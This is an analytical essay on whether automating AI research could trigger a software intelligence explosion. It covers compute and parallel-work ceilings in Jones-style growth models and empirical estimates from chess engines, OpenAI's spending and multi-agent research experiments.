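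A company that automates its research will also have far more than eight chips. It can already test improvements that appear at today's scale, so with fixed hardware it would miss only those that appear at larger scales. Nobody knows how much future progress will come from those larger-scale improvements.

### The case against a compute ceiling

Davidson argues that estimates from manufacturing overstate how tight a constraint compute would be. The estimates come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas automation would change it by orders of magnitude. They also cover only the effect of adding workers to a factory, not the effect of making workers smarter or faster.

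Over longer periods, economists find values of ρ closer to zero. Davidson cites Jones's explanation that industries need time to invent methods suited to a new mix of inputs. An industry might take decades, but Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. He adds that, in principle, enough of them could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads and need no experimental compute. He doesn't consider this practical, and it would save no hardware, because AI researchers need chips to think.

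Another argument is that better software lets a company run more experiments as well as more AI researchers. If an improvement halves the computation a model needs, the company can run twice as many experiments of the same quality on the same chips. When the numbers of researchers and experiments both double, research input doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the condition for an explosion is again that r exceeds 1. The ceiling would still limit the initial jump, which happens before software has had time to improve.

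This way around a computing shortage fails if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Better software lets a company train a more capable model on the same chips, so a full-sized experiment still takes as many chips as before. Davidson answers that the world could run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down. Josephson calls this a fair point but suspects that "small" now means something different. A leading company's small experiment may use hundreds of H100s, which is a tiny part of a full training run but enough to reveal many improvements that depend on scale.

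History also counts against a strongly negative ρ if K means raw computation. By one rough estimate, the compute available for AI experiments grew about 100 million-fold between 2012 and 2025, while the number of researchers at the frontier grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If ρ were −0.4 and the inputs had equal weight today, compute would have been so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by only about 1 percent, which few people would accept. Companies would also have spent a shrinking share of their budgets on compute as it got cheaper, but that share grew.

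Both arguments are weaker if K means full-sized experiments. The number of these experiments has changed far less than raw computation, and each one has become more expensive, so we would expect the compute bill to rise if the inputs were complements. The historical record therefore weakens the compute objection if K means raw computation but leaves it largely intact if K means full-sized experiments, much as Whitfill and Wu's two estimates did.

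Davidson also considers the low ceilings implausible. He doubts that unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by less than ten times, and finds even a limit of 30 times hard to believe. These researchers would have several ways to get more from the same chips, and only one has to work. The interviews give this judgment limited support. Three of the five interviewees gave at least one answer of ten or more, and two put the speed-up at about three or less. But they were asked about 900 times the labour at human ability, which is a much smaller change than unlimited superintelligent labour.

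Davidson's best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0. He says the difference matters little in the early stages, when AI labour is ten to a thousand times the human contribution. But the earlier table shows a threefold gap at 900 times the labour, where research input rises 10-fold in one case and 30-fold in the other. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, better software could raise effective training compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

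Experiments inside AI companies could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both. The last question helps isolate the limit on parallel work, because doubling both inputs makes neither scarcer relative to the other. If managers expected less than twice the progress, the shortfall would have to come from duplicated effort, coordination or steps that can't overlap.

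## Growth models that include a ceiling on parallel research

If scarce chips limit research, a company can buy more of them, but a ceiling on parallel work rises only when tools and methods improve. A growth model with such a ceiling must therefore assume how fast it rises, and whether an explosion happens depends largely on that assumption.

### Tying the ceiling to the level of software

Ho and Whitfill include a repair in the technical appendix to their post and credit it to the economist Phil Trammell. It uses the same constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula as the compute models, but combines research input R with the level of software A instead of combining labour with chips. The exponent ρ is below zero, so plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. If the rest of the Jones equation stays as it was, the repaired version is

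dA/dt = θ A^(1−β) [αA^ρ + (1−α)R^ρ]^(λ/ρ)

The bracket raised to the power 1/ρ is the effective research input, which is then raised to the power λ as before. Suppose A and R both start at 1, the two weights are equal and ρ is −0.2. Effective research input cannot exceed 32 times A, however large R becomes. With λ at 0.6, the pace of progress is then at most eight times its starting level. If software initially grew at a rate of 1 a year, even infinitely many researchers would need about four weeks to double it.

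But the limit is 32 times A, so it rises whenever software improves. In the standard scenario, labour jumps 900-fold on the day of full automation and then grows in proportion to software. R is therefore always 900 times A, and effective research input is about ten times A, so each doubling of software still doubles effective research input. As in the original model, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, and with β at 0.25 the software level still reaches infinity.

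Adding the ceiling lowers the initial pace of progress from 59 times the old pace to four times, and delays the singularity from 18 days to eight and a half months. Even with infinitely many researchers on the first day, the singularity would take a little over four months. So this equation no longer produces infinite progress in five minutes, but it still produces a software intelligence explosion.

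That result depends on using the level of software as a proxy for everything that helps researchers work in parallel. This is partly reasonable, since more efficient training shortens experiments. It is less obvious that halving the compute needed to train a model would let twice as many researchers divide up a problem without getting in one another's way.

### Parallelization technology

In his July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Trammell, who had earlier worked with Jones at Stanford, treats the ability to work in parallel as a separate technology. He notes that a manufacturer who doubles every input can produce at least twice as much by building a second copy of the same factory. A laboratory that doubles its staff may not double its discoveries, because a second team that repeats the first team's work discovers nothing new. Extra researchers help only if someone can find different useful tasks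 for them to do at the same time and then combine the results.

His robot factory, which today's engineers could not make twice as productive in ten minutes, also shows how the limit can change. Suppose engineers must test every change on the real production line, which can handle one test at a time, and each test takes a day. A hundred engineers might supply all the changes worth testing, and a thousand more would add almost nothing. If the factory then gets an accurate simulator that can run a thousand tests a day, most of the extra engineers have something to do. Better robots could also help by rebuilding the line faster after each change. But people must first develop the simulator, which takes research and therefore time.

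Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for the tools and methods that let researchers divide, coordinate and recombine their work. In his model, effective research input is min(R, P), the smaller of the raw research input, R, and the amount that existing parallelization technology can put to use, P. A company with a million AI researchers but tools that can organise only ten thousand would progress as if it had ten thousand.

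One example he gives is Anthropic's agent teams, in which software coordinates many AI agents so that a single project can use more computing power at once. A million AI researchers would be worth having only if they made plans that didn't repeat one another, learned from each other's results, spread themselves sensibly over the promising directions and combined their findings. P also depends on how long experiments take, because even perfect coordination would not shorten a training run.

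AI researchers may be far easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge and the same account of the project, so they don't need years of training or weeks of settling in, and they can share code and experiment logs. Trammell therefore thinks that switching from human to AI researchers could cause a large one-time increase in the number that can work together. But he argues that this number would still be finite, so a workforce that keeps growing fast enough may still reach that limit.

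Chan and colleagues calculate that at full automation, even the current rate of efficiency improvement would multiply the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow by the same factor, which gave universities, companies and funding agencies time to work out how to organise the newcomers. Chan and colleagues warn that the usual models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour, citing *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, the technical paper behind Trammell's report.

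### Three ways the ceiling could rise

What happens after full automation depends on how P grows, and Trammell distinguishes three cases:

- Parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research input grows. The ceiling never gets in the way, and the forecast of the conventional model survives.
- It improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier. An explosion still happens, but takes longer.
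- It improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate does not go on rising indefinitely.

None of these cases makes an explosion more likely than it is in the Jones model. If the returns to research, r, are below 1, neither model produces an explosion. If r is above 1, the Jones model produces one, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on how fast P rises.

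### A worked version

A simplified model, which is not Trammell's own, shows how much difference this makes:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) min(R, P)^λ, with R = A and P = A^π

Here π is an exponent that measures how much the ceiling rises as software improves. If π is 1, doubling software doubles the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If π is 0.5, it raises that number by 41 percent, and if π is zero, the number stays the same.

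A, R and P all start at 1, so software initially grows at a rate of 1 a year and the ceiling starts to matter immediately. For any π below 1, P falls behind R as soon as software improves. Effective research input is then A^π, and the growth rate of software becomes

g_A = A^(λπ−β)

This has the same form as the equation for a Jones model with full automation, except that λπ has replaced λ. The singularity, if there is one, comes after 1/(λπ−β) years. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25, as in the earlier examples, the results are:

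| π | Effect of each doubling of software on the growth rate | Software after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rises by 27% | 3.4 | 31 | – | 2.9 years |
| 0.8 | rises by 17% | 3.1 | 15 | – | 4.3 years |
| 0.6 | rises by 8% | 2.9 | 9.6 | 1,400 | 9.1 years |
| 0.417 | no change | 2.7 | 7.4 | 150 | none |
| 0.3 | falls by 5% | 2.6 | 6.5 | 73 | none |
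| 0 | falls by 16% | 2.4 | 5.1 | 26 | none |

A π of 1 or more gives the same result as the Jones model, because research input is then always the limiting factor. Values between 0.417 and 1 delay the singularity, and at 0.417 growth is exponential. Below 0.417, growth slows down, but progress does not stop even when π is zero, as in the Jones model with a fixed research workforce.

These ranges match Trammell's three cases with one adjustment. The simplified model sets research input equal to the level of software, so P cannot rise faster than one but more slowly than the other. His middle case therefore becomes the range in which the ceiling rises more slowly than research input but fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of the problems.

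In the first year, outcomes range only from 2.4 to 3.4. Someone watching an AI company's progress would have trouble telling whether growth was heading for an explosion or already slowing, especially since estimates of current software progress differ by about as much.

### How strong the returns to research have to be

Growth accelerates in this model if λπ is larger than β, which is the same as

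π > 1/r

When the returns to research, r, are higher, an explosion is possible even if the ceiling rises more slowly. The threshold of 0.417 in the example comes from setting r to 2.4. Empirical estimates are lower, with Chan and colleagues reporting that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates for three branches of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9. An explosion would require π to be above 0.53 if r is 1.9 and above 0.83 if r is 1.2, in which case the ceiling would have to rise nearly as fast as the number of researchers. The estimates are also very uncertain. For two of the three branches, the 90 percent intervals extend below 1, where no value of π would produce an explosion.

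*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) reaches the same condition by considering a company that moves a growing share of its AI researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety or oversight. Software grows at the same rate whether those researchers are busy elsewhere or have nothing useful to do, so the result also applies to a ceiling on parallel work.

With r at about 1.39, the explosion turns into exponential growth if only 53 percent of the AI researchers can find useful work when software is ten times as good as at the start, and only 15 percent when it is a thousand times as good. This limit is severe but conceivable for a workforce that has grown a thousandfold.

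Losing a constant share of the workforce has a much milder effect. If half of all AI researchers were always idle, the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.25 would reach its singularity after 4.3 years instead of 2.9. An explosion can still happen when a company wastes much of its labour, as long as the wasted share doesn't keep growing.

### Where the ceiling starts

The worked model assumes that today's researchers already supply as much research input as today's tools can use, but the tools could probably handle more. If the tools at the time of automation can use ten times the existing research input, and π is 0.6, the Jones model remains exactly right for the first two and a half years, while software improves about 320-fold. The workforce then reaches the ceiling. The singularity comes 3.7 years after automation, much closer to the original 2.9 than to the 9.1 in the table.

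In that calculation, the workforce grows from its present size. In the standard scenario, the workforce jumps 900-fold on the first day, and the height of the ceiling on that day matters much more. The next table uses the same λ and β, with research input at 900 times the level of software throughout.

| Research input that the first day's tools can use | Pace on the first day | Singularity if π = 1 | Singularity if π = 0.6 |
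|---|---|---|---|
| 900 times today's | 59 times today's | 18 days | 8 weeks |
| 100 times | 16 times | 9 weeks | 7 months |
| 10 times | 4 times | 9 months | 2.3 years |
| the same as today's | the same as today's | 2.9 years | 9.1 years |

Trammell expects the switch to AI researchers to cause a one-time jump. This would raise the starting point, moving a forecast up this table, but would have no lasting effect on π. A forecaster who knew only the starting point could predict much about the first weeks but not whether progress would keep accelerating.

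Progress can also be very fast without an explosion. Suppose the first day's tools can use 100 times today's research input, but π is only 0.3, so growth slows from the start. Software would still improve about 43,000-fold in the first year, compared with 2.7-fold at the old pace. At the end of the year, it would still be improving more than seven times as fast as before automation. People preparing for the consequences would notice little difference between that year and the start of an explosion.

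### Dividing the easiest tasks first

λ could fall as the workforce grows, instead of staying constant up to a ceiling, because researchers take on the most easily divided tasks first. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse suggest this version in a note to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

Suppose λ starts at 0.6 and falls by 0.1 with every tenfold increase in the number of researchers. It reaches zero when the workforce is a million times its original size.

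| Workforce | Pace if λ stays at 0.6 | Pace if λ falls |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 times | 63 | 22 |
| 1 million times | 4,000 | 63 |

After that, more researchers add nothing. Up to a tenfold increase, the two versions would be almost impossible to tell apart in real data.

If the workforce grows in proportion to software and β is 0.25, growth accelerates until λ has fallen to 0.25. This takes about three and a half years, by which time software is roughly 3,200 times as good as at the start and is improving at about four times the initial rate. The growth rate then falls. In the Jones model, software would already have reached infinity by that date, whereas here the explosion is replaced by a long burst of fast progress.

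In Trammell's model, a new simulator or a better system for managing agents makes room for more researchers. The illustration just given leaves out this effect. Its λ depends only on the number of researchers, so software could improve a millionfold without making any more tasks divisible. That seems too pessimistic. If better software also made the remaining tasks easier to divide, λ would fall more slowly, and the outcome would again depend on whether tools improve fast enough to keep up with the workforce.

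MacAskill and Moorhouse describe their version as somewhat closer to Alwyn Young's 1998 model. Young was one of the economists who fixed the early growth models by letting the variety of products grow with the population.

### Raising the ceiling on purpose

The worked model treats P as a by-product of better software, but a company with idle AI researchers would presumably assign some of them to raising it. Trammell allows for this, and says that forecasters need to estimate the returns to investing in parallelization technology. But he points out that raising the ceiling is a research problem like any other, subject to the same constraints.

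A small extension makes the difficulty clearer. Suppose researchers are so plentiful that P is always the scarce factor, and the company devotes half of the usable research to raising P. Research on coordination has its own parallel-returns exponent, λ_P, and its own difficulty exponent, β_P. The growth rate of P is then proportional to

P^(λ_P − β_P)

If λ_P is larger than β_P, each increase in P makes the next one come faster, and the ceiling rises at an accelerating rate until researchers become scarce again. If λ_P is smaller, the ceiling rises more and more slowly, and software progress eventually slows down with it. This is the usual condition for an explosion, applied to the technology of coordination. Moving half of the usable researchers from software to coordination immediately slows software progress by about a third if λ is 0.6.

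Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a network of research sectors in which discoveries and automation in one sector make research in the others more productive. They derive a condition under which growth keeps accelerating, which accounts for both these links and an economic loop in which higher output funds more research. Parallelization technology could be another sector in such a network, but unlike progress in the other sectors, progress in it would be worth nothing to a company that was short of researchers.

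In Tadepalli's model, more capable AI raises the ceiling set by human-only tasks, but only greater efficiency supplies more AI researchers. A company limited by parallel work would face a similar choice between improving the tools that organise its agents and running more agents. With a thousand agents, it would gain nothing from tools that can organise a million, and it would gain little from running a million agents if its tools could organise only a thousand.

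### Objections to the repaired models

An exponent such as π can be as misleading as λ when a forecaster extends it far beyond the evidence. With any π above 1/r, software's doubling time keeps shrinking, eventually to a second or less. But if every round of research takes at least a day and can improve software by at most 5 percent, software cannot double in less than two weeks, however good the tools are. Such a limit removes the singularity in Trammell's middle case. As with the original model, the limit matters for a forecast only if progress reaches it during the forecast period.

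Another weakness is that P combines two limits, one on coordination and the other on the serial depth of experiments. The tighter limit sets the pace of research, and the two may rise at very different speeds. AI could greatly improve coordination, particularly if systems learned to exchange their internal states directly instead of writing messages to one another, but this would not shorten experiments. A model with a single ceiling could therefore show a large jump at the moment of automation even if only the coordination limit had risen and the time needed for training runs still limited research.

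The sudden switch in min(R, P) is also unrealistic. In the simplified model, the last researcher below the ceiling contributes as much as the Jones equation implies, and the next one contributes nothing. Ho and Whitfill's version avoids this because its constraint tightens gradually, but the constraint then also affects progress well below the ceiling. A forecaster has to estimate ρ and the weights to know by how much. They acknowledge that the gradual constraint makes the model harder to estimate.

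### Why π is hard to estimate

Trammell calls how fast parallelization technology improves an important and barely studied question. Past data give little direct evidence about the ceiling, but he believes it has usually stayed ahead of the supply of researchers, which would put a lower bound on π. In the steady state of the Jones model, technology grows r times as fast as research input. If software grows at a rate of 1 a year and r is 2.4, research input grows at about 0.417 a year. For parallelization technology to keep up indefinitely, P has to grow at least that fast, so π must be at least 0.417, which is also the threshold for an explosion. So if the ceiling has kept pace with researchers over a long period of steady growth, and keeps responding to better software as it did before, automation should at worst bring exponential growth and could well bring an explosion.

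This argument has two weaknesses. First, the ceiling may have started far above the number of researchers and risen more slowly than they did, in which case the gap has been shrinking. Second, many of the improvements in coordination came from outside AI, such as from email, shared code libraries and better management. They arrived over the same years as better AI software, but better AI software didn't cause them. If AI software suddenly improved a hundred times as fast, those other improvements would not speed up to match, and π would be lower after automation than the record suggests.

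Trammell may also be wrong about the past, and the ceiling on parallel work may have limited AI research for years. Software could still have grown steadily if the ceiling rose just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty of research. In the simplified model, π would then equal 1/r, and adding AI researchers would not speed up progress unless the switch to AI raised the ceiling. Existing estimates of r would also be too low, because they would count researchers who had nothing useful to do.

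One could measure π directly by comparing how many researchers can usefully work on the same problem before and after software improves. Trammell proposes experiments with growing teams of AI agents. For example, the largest useful team might be 50 agents one year, after which software improves threefold. If the largest useful team a year later is 150 agents, π is 1 and the worked model has a singularity at 2.9 years. If it is 100, π is about 0.63 and the model's singularity comes at 7.8 years. If it is 75, π is about 0.37 and the model has no singularity, with growth slowing down. An experimenter would therefore have to locate the point at which extra agents stop helping precisely, which is hard when their usefulness declines gradually.

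The timing of the measurement also matters. If it spans the switch from human to AI researchers, the one-time jump in coordination would look like a very high π, and a forecaster who projected it forward would wrongly expect the ceiling to keep rising as quickly. Measurements taken entirely after the switch would avoid that mistake, but by then the workforce would already be growing at the speed the forecast was meant to anticipate.

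## Evidence on how well research runs in parallel

A forecaster who wants to predict the effect of a sudden surge of AI researchers needs a value for λ, but most of the available data come from periods of steady growth, which reveal only r. Suppose research input in some field has grown at a rate of 0.5 a year and technology at a rate of 1.2 a year. Then r is 2.4, and all three of these pairs fit the record equally well:

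| λ | β | Past growth of technology | Jump in pace from 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.125 | 1.2 a year | 8-fold |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 1.2 a year | 59-fold |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 a year | 3,500-fold |

When λ doubles, β doubles too, so the greater benefit of extra researchers exactly offsets the faster rise in difficulty. A longer record would not help an economist tell the rows apart if growth stayed steady. The record must include an abrupt change in research input, because the first response to such a change depends only on λ.

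Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much harder it is to separate λ from β when research input and technology rise together. The effective number of observations is the actual number multiplied by one minus the square of the correlation between input and technology. For the United States between 1948 and 2014 the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of data provide about three effective observations.

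### What the American data can show

Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, including Jones, used these data to estimate an r of about 1/3 for the whole economy. Productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, and dividing the first by the second gives 0.27. Erdil and colleagues fitted the full Jones equation to the same data and got an r of 0.25, with a standard error of 0.06 if λ is positive.

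Their estimate of λ was 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82. With 900 times the labour, progress would speed up 32-fold if λ were one standard error below the estimate, and more than two million-fold if it were one standard error above.

The fit could not even rule out a λ of zero at the usual significance level. Bloom's team had assumed a λ of 1 and concluded that ideas were getting harder to find. Erdil and colleagues answer that without this assumption, the data give only weak evidence that the measured research had any effect on productivity.

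The fault may lie in how Bloom's team counted researchers. They divided spending on intellectual property by the earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives a rough count. Other studies point to a λ well below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to extra research input, as would happen if researchers got in one another's way.

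### Chess programs

The best data on software come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers measure how much each new version improves, so Erdil and colleagues had 255 observations of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024. They used the number of tests a day on the project's shared testing platform as the research input. That number did not rise in step with the program's strength, so they could estimate both exponents.

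The estimates were 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and 0.83 for r, and the standard error of λ was only 0.08. With a λ of 0.39, ten times as many tests make progress 2.5 times as fast, and 900 times as many make it 14 times as fast if the power law holds that far.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and its testing by 23 percent, so dividing the growth rates would have given an r of 2.4, nearly three times as high. Growth was too uneven for that method to work. Most estimates for AI come from fields where researchers have little more data than average growth rates.

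Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* gives its chess estimate more weight than its others because the data are better. It calls this estimate weak evidence against runaway progress, since r is slightly below 1 but its margin of error includes values above 1.

This evidence on λ has two weaknesses. First, developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so some of the progress that appears to come from the tests may come from the ideas. Second, the input is the number of tests rather than people, so the evidence shows the effect of running more experiments at once. Adding researchers who have to think of those experiments could have a larger or smaller effect.

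### Computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models

For other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only the average rate of progress in each field over several years. In computer vision, for example, the computing power needed for a given result halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. They measured research input by the number of people publishing papers. Because one growth rate cannot determine three unknowns, they started from deliberately vague assumptions about the exponents and updated them on the data. The table gives medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

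| Field | λ | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 (0.3 to 6.0) | 1.0 (0.2 to 4.1) | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 (0.3 to 6.7) | 1.0 (0.2 to 3.9) | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Logic solvers | 2.1 (0.4 to 11.3) | 0.6 (0.1 to 2.9) | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1.3 (0.2 to 5.8) | 1.3 (0.3 to 5.0) | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, and its figure measures how few attempts the system needs. Logic solvers and linear programming are older branches of software that search for solutions under constraints.

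All four medians for λ are above 1, but this is weak evidence that researchers rarely duplicate one another's work. The starting assumptions gave λ a median of 1 and allowed values far above it, and the data did little to narrow the range. Before the update, the 90 percent interval for λ ran from 0.08 to 12.7, so its upper end was about 160 times its lower end. In computer vision, the update reduced that ratio to 21, while it reduced the same ratio for r from about 1,400 to 3.

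An interval this wide is of little use for predicting a surge. For computer vision, 900 times the labour would speed up progress about sevenfold at the lower end of the range, nearly 15,000-fold at the median, and by a factor of more than 10^17 at the upper end.

Ho and Whitfill used the same method in 2025, but they counted papers instead of authors and added language models. Language models have the highest central estimate of r, at 1.9, and the only 90 percent interval entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill attribute the unrealistic values of λ to a lack of data, and hope that the ratio r is more reliable than its parts.

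They also doubt their input measure, because ideas cross between fields. For example, many language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work in computer vision. Counting only language papers omits that work, but including all of computer vision would add thousands of papers with no bearing on language. To measure output, they had to assume that software improved at a constant rate, although the arrival of models that reason at length before answering may have sped up progress.

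### A calculation from OpenAI's growth

Ho and Whitfill's second method avoids counting papers. They estimate that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's spending on compute grew at a rate of 1.3 a year, or 3.7-fold, and its staff at 0.85 a year, or 2.3-fold. Giving compute a weight of two thirds, research input grew at

(0.67 × 1.3) + (0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 1.15 a year

They put software progress at threefold a year, or 1.1 in natural log units. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96, and any weight in the range they consider plausible gives an r between 0.93 and 0.99. With a fixed stock of chips, the returns that matter for an explosion would be about a third of that.

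This method ignores research done elsewhere that OpenAI draws on. Academia's staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of research input and raise r. The method also assumes steady growth throughout, so it provides no information about λ, however good the figures for OpenAI are.

The largest uncertainty is the speed of software progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, including improvements made after initial training, with an 80 percent interval of twofold to 50-fold. In the OpenAI calculation, tenfold progress gives an r of 2.0, twofold gives 0.6, and 50-fold gives 3.4.

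Ho adds that such figures could be too high if much of the measured progress depended on ever larger training runs. On balance, he now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before.

### Ten agents on one training program

An experiment can create the surge that historical data lack. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents improve programs that train small models. In the main comparison, the agents worked on a language model that had to fit into 16 megabytes and train within ten minutes on eight H100 chips. For each trial, an agent proposed a change, edited the code and submitted it for training. A separate program that the agents could not edit measured how well the model predicted text.

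The researchers compared a single agent with two teams of ten. The agents in one team all had the same instructions, while each agent in the other specialised in one part of the problem, such as the model's structure or the compression of its parameters. All the agents could see earlier results.

| | Trials per hour | Hours for 200 trials | Improvement after 200 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 2.3 | 88 | 0.52% |
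| Ten identical agents | 16.8 | 12 | 0.60% |
| Ten specialists | 18.2 | 11 | 0.73% |

Without interference, ten agents would have completed ten times as many trials per hour as one. The identical agents reached 74 percent of that rate and the specialists 80 percent. Most of the loss came from sharing chips, a job queue and a common record of results. If progress were proportional to the number of trials, λ would be about 0.9.

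Trials per hour are a poor measure of progress, though, because most trials fail. In the main runs on this task and two others, only 45 of 1,197 trials improved on the best program so far. Agents working at the same time may also try the same thing, and they cannot learn from trials that are still running. Ten times as many trials could therefore bring much less than ten times the progress.

The last column of the table compares the teams after equal numbers of trials, when the single agent had been working about eight times as long. Measuring λ requires comparing the teams after equal time, or comparing how long they take to reach the same result. The specialists finished their 200 trials in 11 hours. In that time, one agent working at its average rate would have completed about 25.

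Still, the results are encouraging for parallel work. Both teams of ten got further in half a day than the single agent did in more than three and a half days. The teams reached the single agent's final result at least seven times as fast if it was still improving near the end, but their advantage was smaller if it found its best program early and then stopped improving. Each arrangement ran only once, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.60 percent could be luck.

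When the specialists continued to 900 trials, their total improvement rose only from 0.73 to 0.81 percent. This slowdown is mostly the effect of β, because the number of agents stayed the same while improvements became harder to find. If a larger team used up the easy improvements and moved on to the hard ones, comparing it with a smaller team could make that effect look like a limit on parallel work.

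*AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes another system, from Meta, that gave each of eight agents its own chip and let it start new experiments without waiting for the others. Eight chips ran about eight times as many experiments as one, which is closer to proportional scaling than the previous system achieved.

On 30 machine-learning competitions, the system's average result beat 81.5 percent of entries after 24 hours and 83.1 percent after 72. The system used eight agents both times, so this small gain reflects extra time rather than extra agents. The gain somewhat understates the progress, since each further percentile is harder to gain than the last. But tripling the number of experiments did not triple the result, which is another reason not to estimate λ from the number of experiments.

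### Duplicated ideas and shared results

Ning and colleagues also grouped the agents' proposals by similar wording to identify duplication. Of the 200 trials by ten identical agents, 135 belonged to groups of similar ideas that more than one agent had proposed, compared with 19 of the specialists' trials. By the researchers' measure of variety, the identical agents produced the equivalent of 41 different ideas and the specialists 135. The single agent produced 62, more than the identical agents, although it spent 32 trials on versions of one change that kept crashing.

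Copies of the same AI model may duplicate much of one another's work unless they are given different jobs. Assigning different jobs removed much of the duplication. A λ measured on identical copies would therefore partly reflect poor organisation, and a company could easily raise it.

Sharing results mattered even more than dividing the work. When the specialists could see only the best score so far, and not what earlier trials had tried or why they had failed, their improvement after 200 trials was 0.33 percent instead of 0.73 percent. They found 3 improvements instead of 16, and none in the last 125 trials. Each agent kept running into the time limit for evaluation after others had already discovered it, so more than 60 percent of trials exceeded the limit, compared with 19 percent when the agents shared results.

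A mathematical model in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (Nunn, Horner and colleagues, 2026) suggests how much this could matter in larger groups. Each researcher in the model has a level of knowledge, and at random moments either moves up one level or copies a colleague who may be at a higher level.

If everyone knows who is ahead, those at the top innovate and everyone else catches up with them. A large group of N researchers then advances about √(2N/π) rungs in the time a lone researcher takes to climb one. The pace grows with the square root of N, so λ is 0.5. Progress is about 24 times as fast with 900 researchers as with one, and about 800 times as fast with a million.

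If nobody knows who is ahead, researchers choose at random between innovating and copying, and they copy colleagues at random. The pace of progress then has a ceiling, however many researchers there are. With the best division of time between innovating and copying, the ceiling is 1.44 times the pace of one researcher working alone, by the paper's formula. In this model, whether there is a ceiling depends only on the quality of information.

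The well-informed group's speed has no upper limit because the model sets no minimum time for an innovation. An innovation can happen at any moment, so with enough people on the top rung, somebody makes the next one almost immediately. If every innovation needed an experiment lasting at least a day, the group could climb at most one rung a day.

### Many separate problems and one chain

AI companies can already use very large numbers of agents productively when the work consists of separate problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. In principle, a company with enough chips could start work on all 4,000 at once. Failure on one problem does not delay the others, so until every problem has an agent, doubling the number of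 agents doubles the number of problems under way, and λ is close to 1.

Improving a single training program is different, because each improvement changes the starting point for the next. In another task from Ning and colleagues, agents had to train a small language model as well as possible in a fixed time. One agent found that part of the model was running on slow code and replaced that code. A later trial used the time saved to train on more data, which produced the largest gain of the run. Two further trials adjusted the amount of data, and a small change to the model's output completed the final version. The run produced five improvements from 200 trials.

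A thousand agents might have found the slow code within minutes. But an agent that tried to add the extra data before anyone fixed the code would have run out of time, and the trial would have looked like a failure. An agent could have tried both changes at once. However, to find such pairs without guidance, a company would have to test combinations, and 20 possible changes have about a million combinations.

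OpenAI's run is therefore good evidence that a company can keep thousands of agents busy, but it doesn't show how fast they could advance a single line of research. AI research includes both work that can run in parallel and work that has to be done in sequence. For example, a company could investigate hundreds of independent ideas for cleaning data at once, while the next generation of its main model still had to wait for the current one.

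### Varying the number of agents

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time. His example is improving the training of NanoGPT, a language model small enough to train many times. Researchers would look for the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work or interfere with one another, then check whether better coordination tools changed that size.

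Every group would start from the same program, which removes most of the effect of rising difficulty. Some of that effect would remain, because a larger group gets further in the time allowed and so meets harder problems. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same improvement would avoid this. In the Jones model, that time is proportional to N^(−λ) for a group of size N, whatever the value of β, because every group solves the same problems.

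Suppose that one agent needs 100 hours to reach the target. The table compares the Jones model, with λ at 0.6, with a version in which five of the 100 hours are a chain of experiments that nobody can shorten:

| Agents | Jones model | With five hours of serial work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| 10 | 25 hours | 29 hours |
| 100 | 6.3 hours | 11 hours |
| 1,000 | 1.6 hours | 6.5 hours |
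| 10,000 | 0.4 hours | 5.4 hours |

With ten agents, the difference is small enough that random variation could hide it. The experiment would need hundreds or thousands of agents, with repeated runs for each number of agents. If each tenfold increase in agents kept cutting the time by the same proportion, the power law would hold at least up to the largest number tested. If the time stopped falling at about five hours, that would be evidence of a ceiling.

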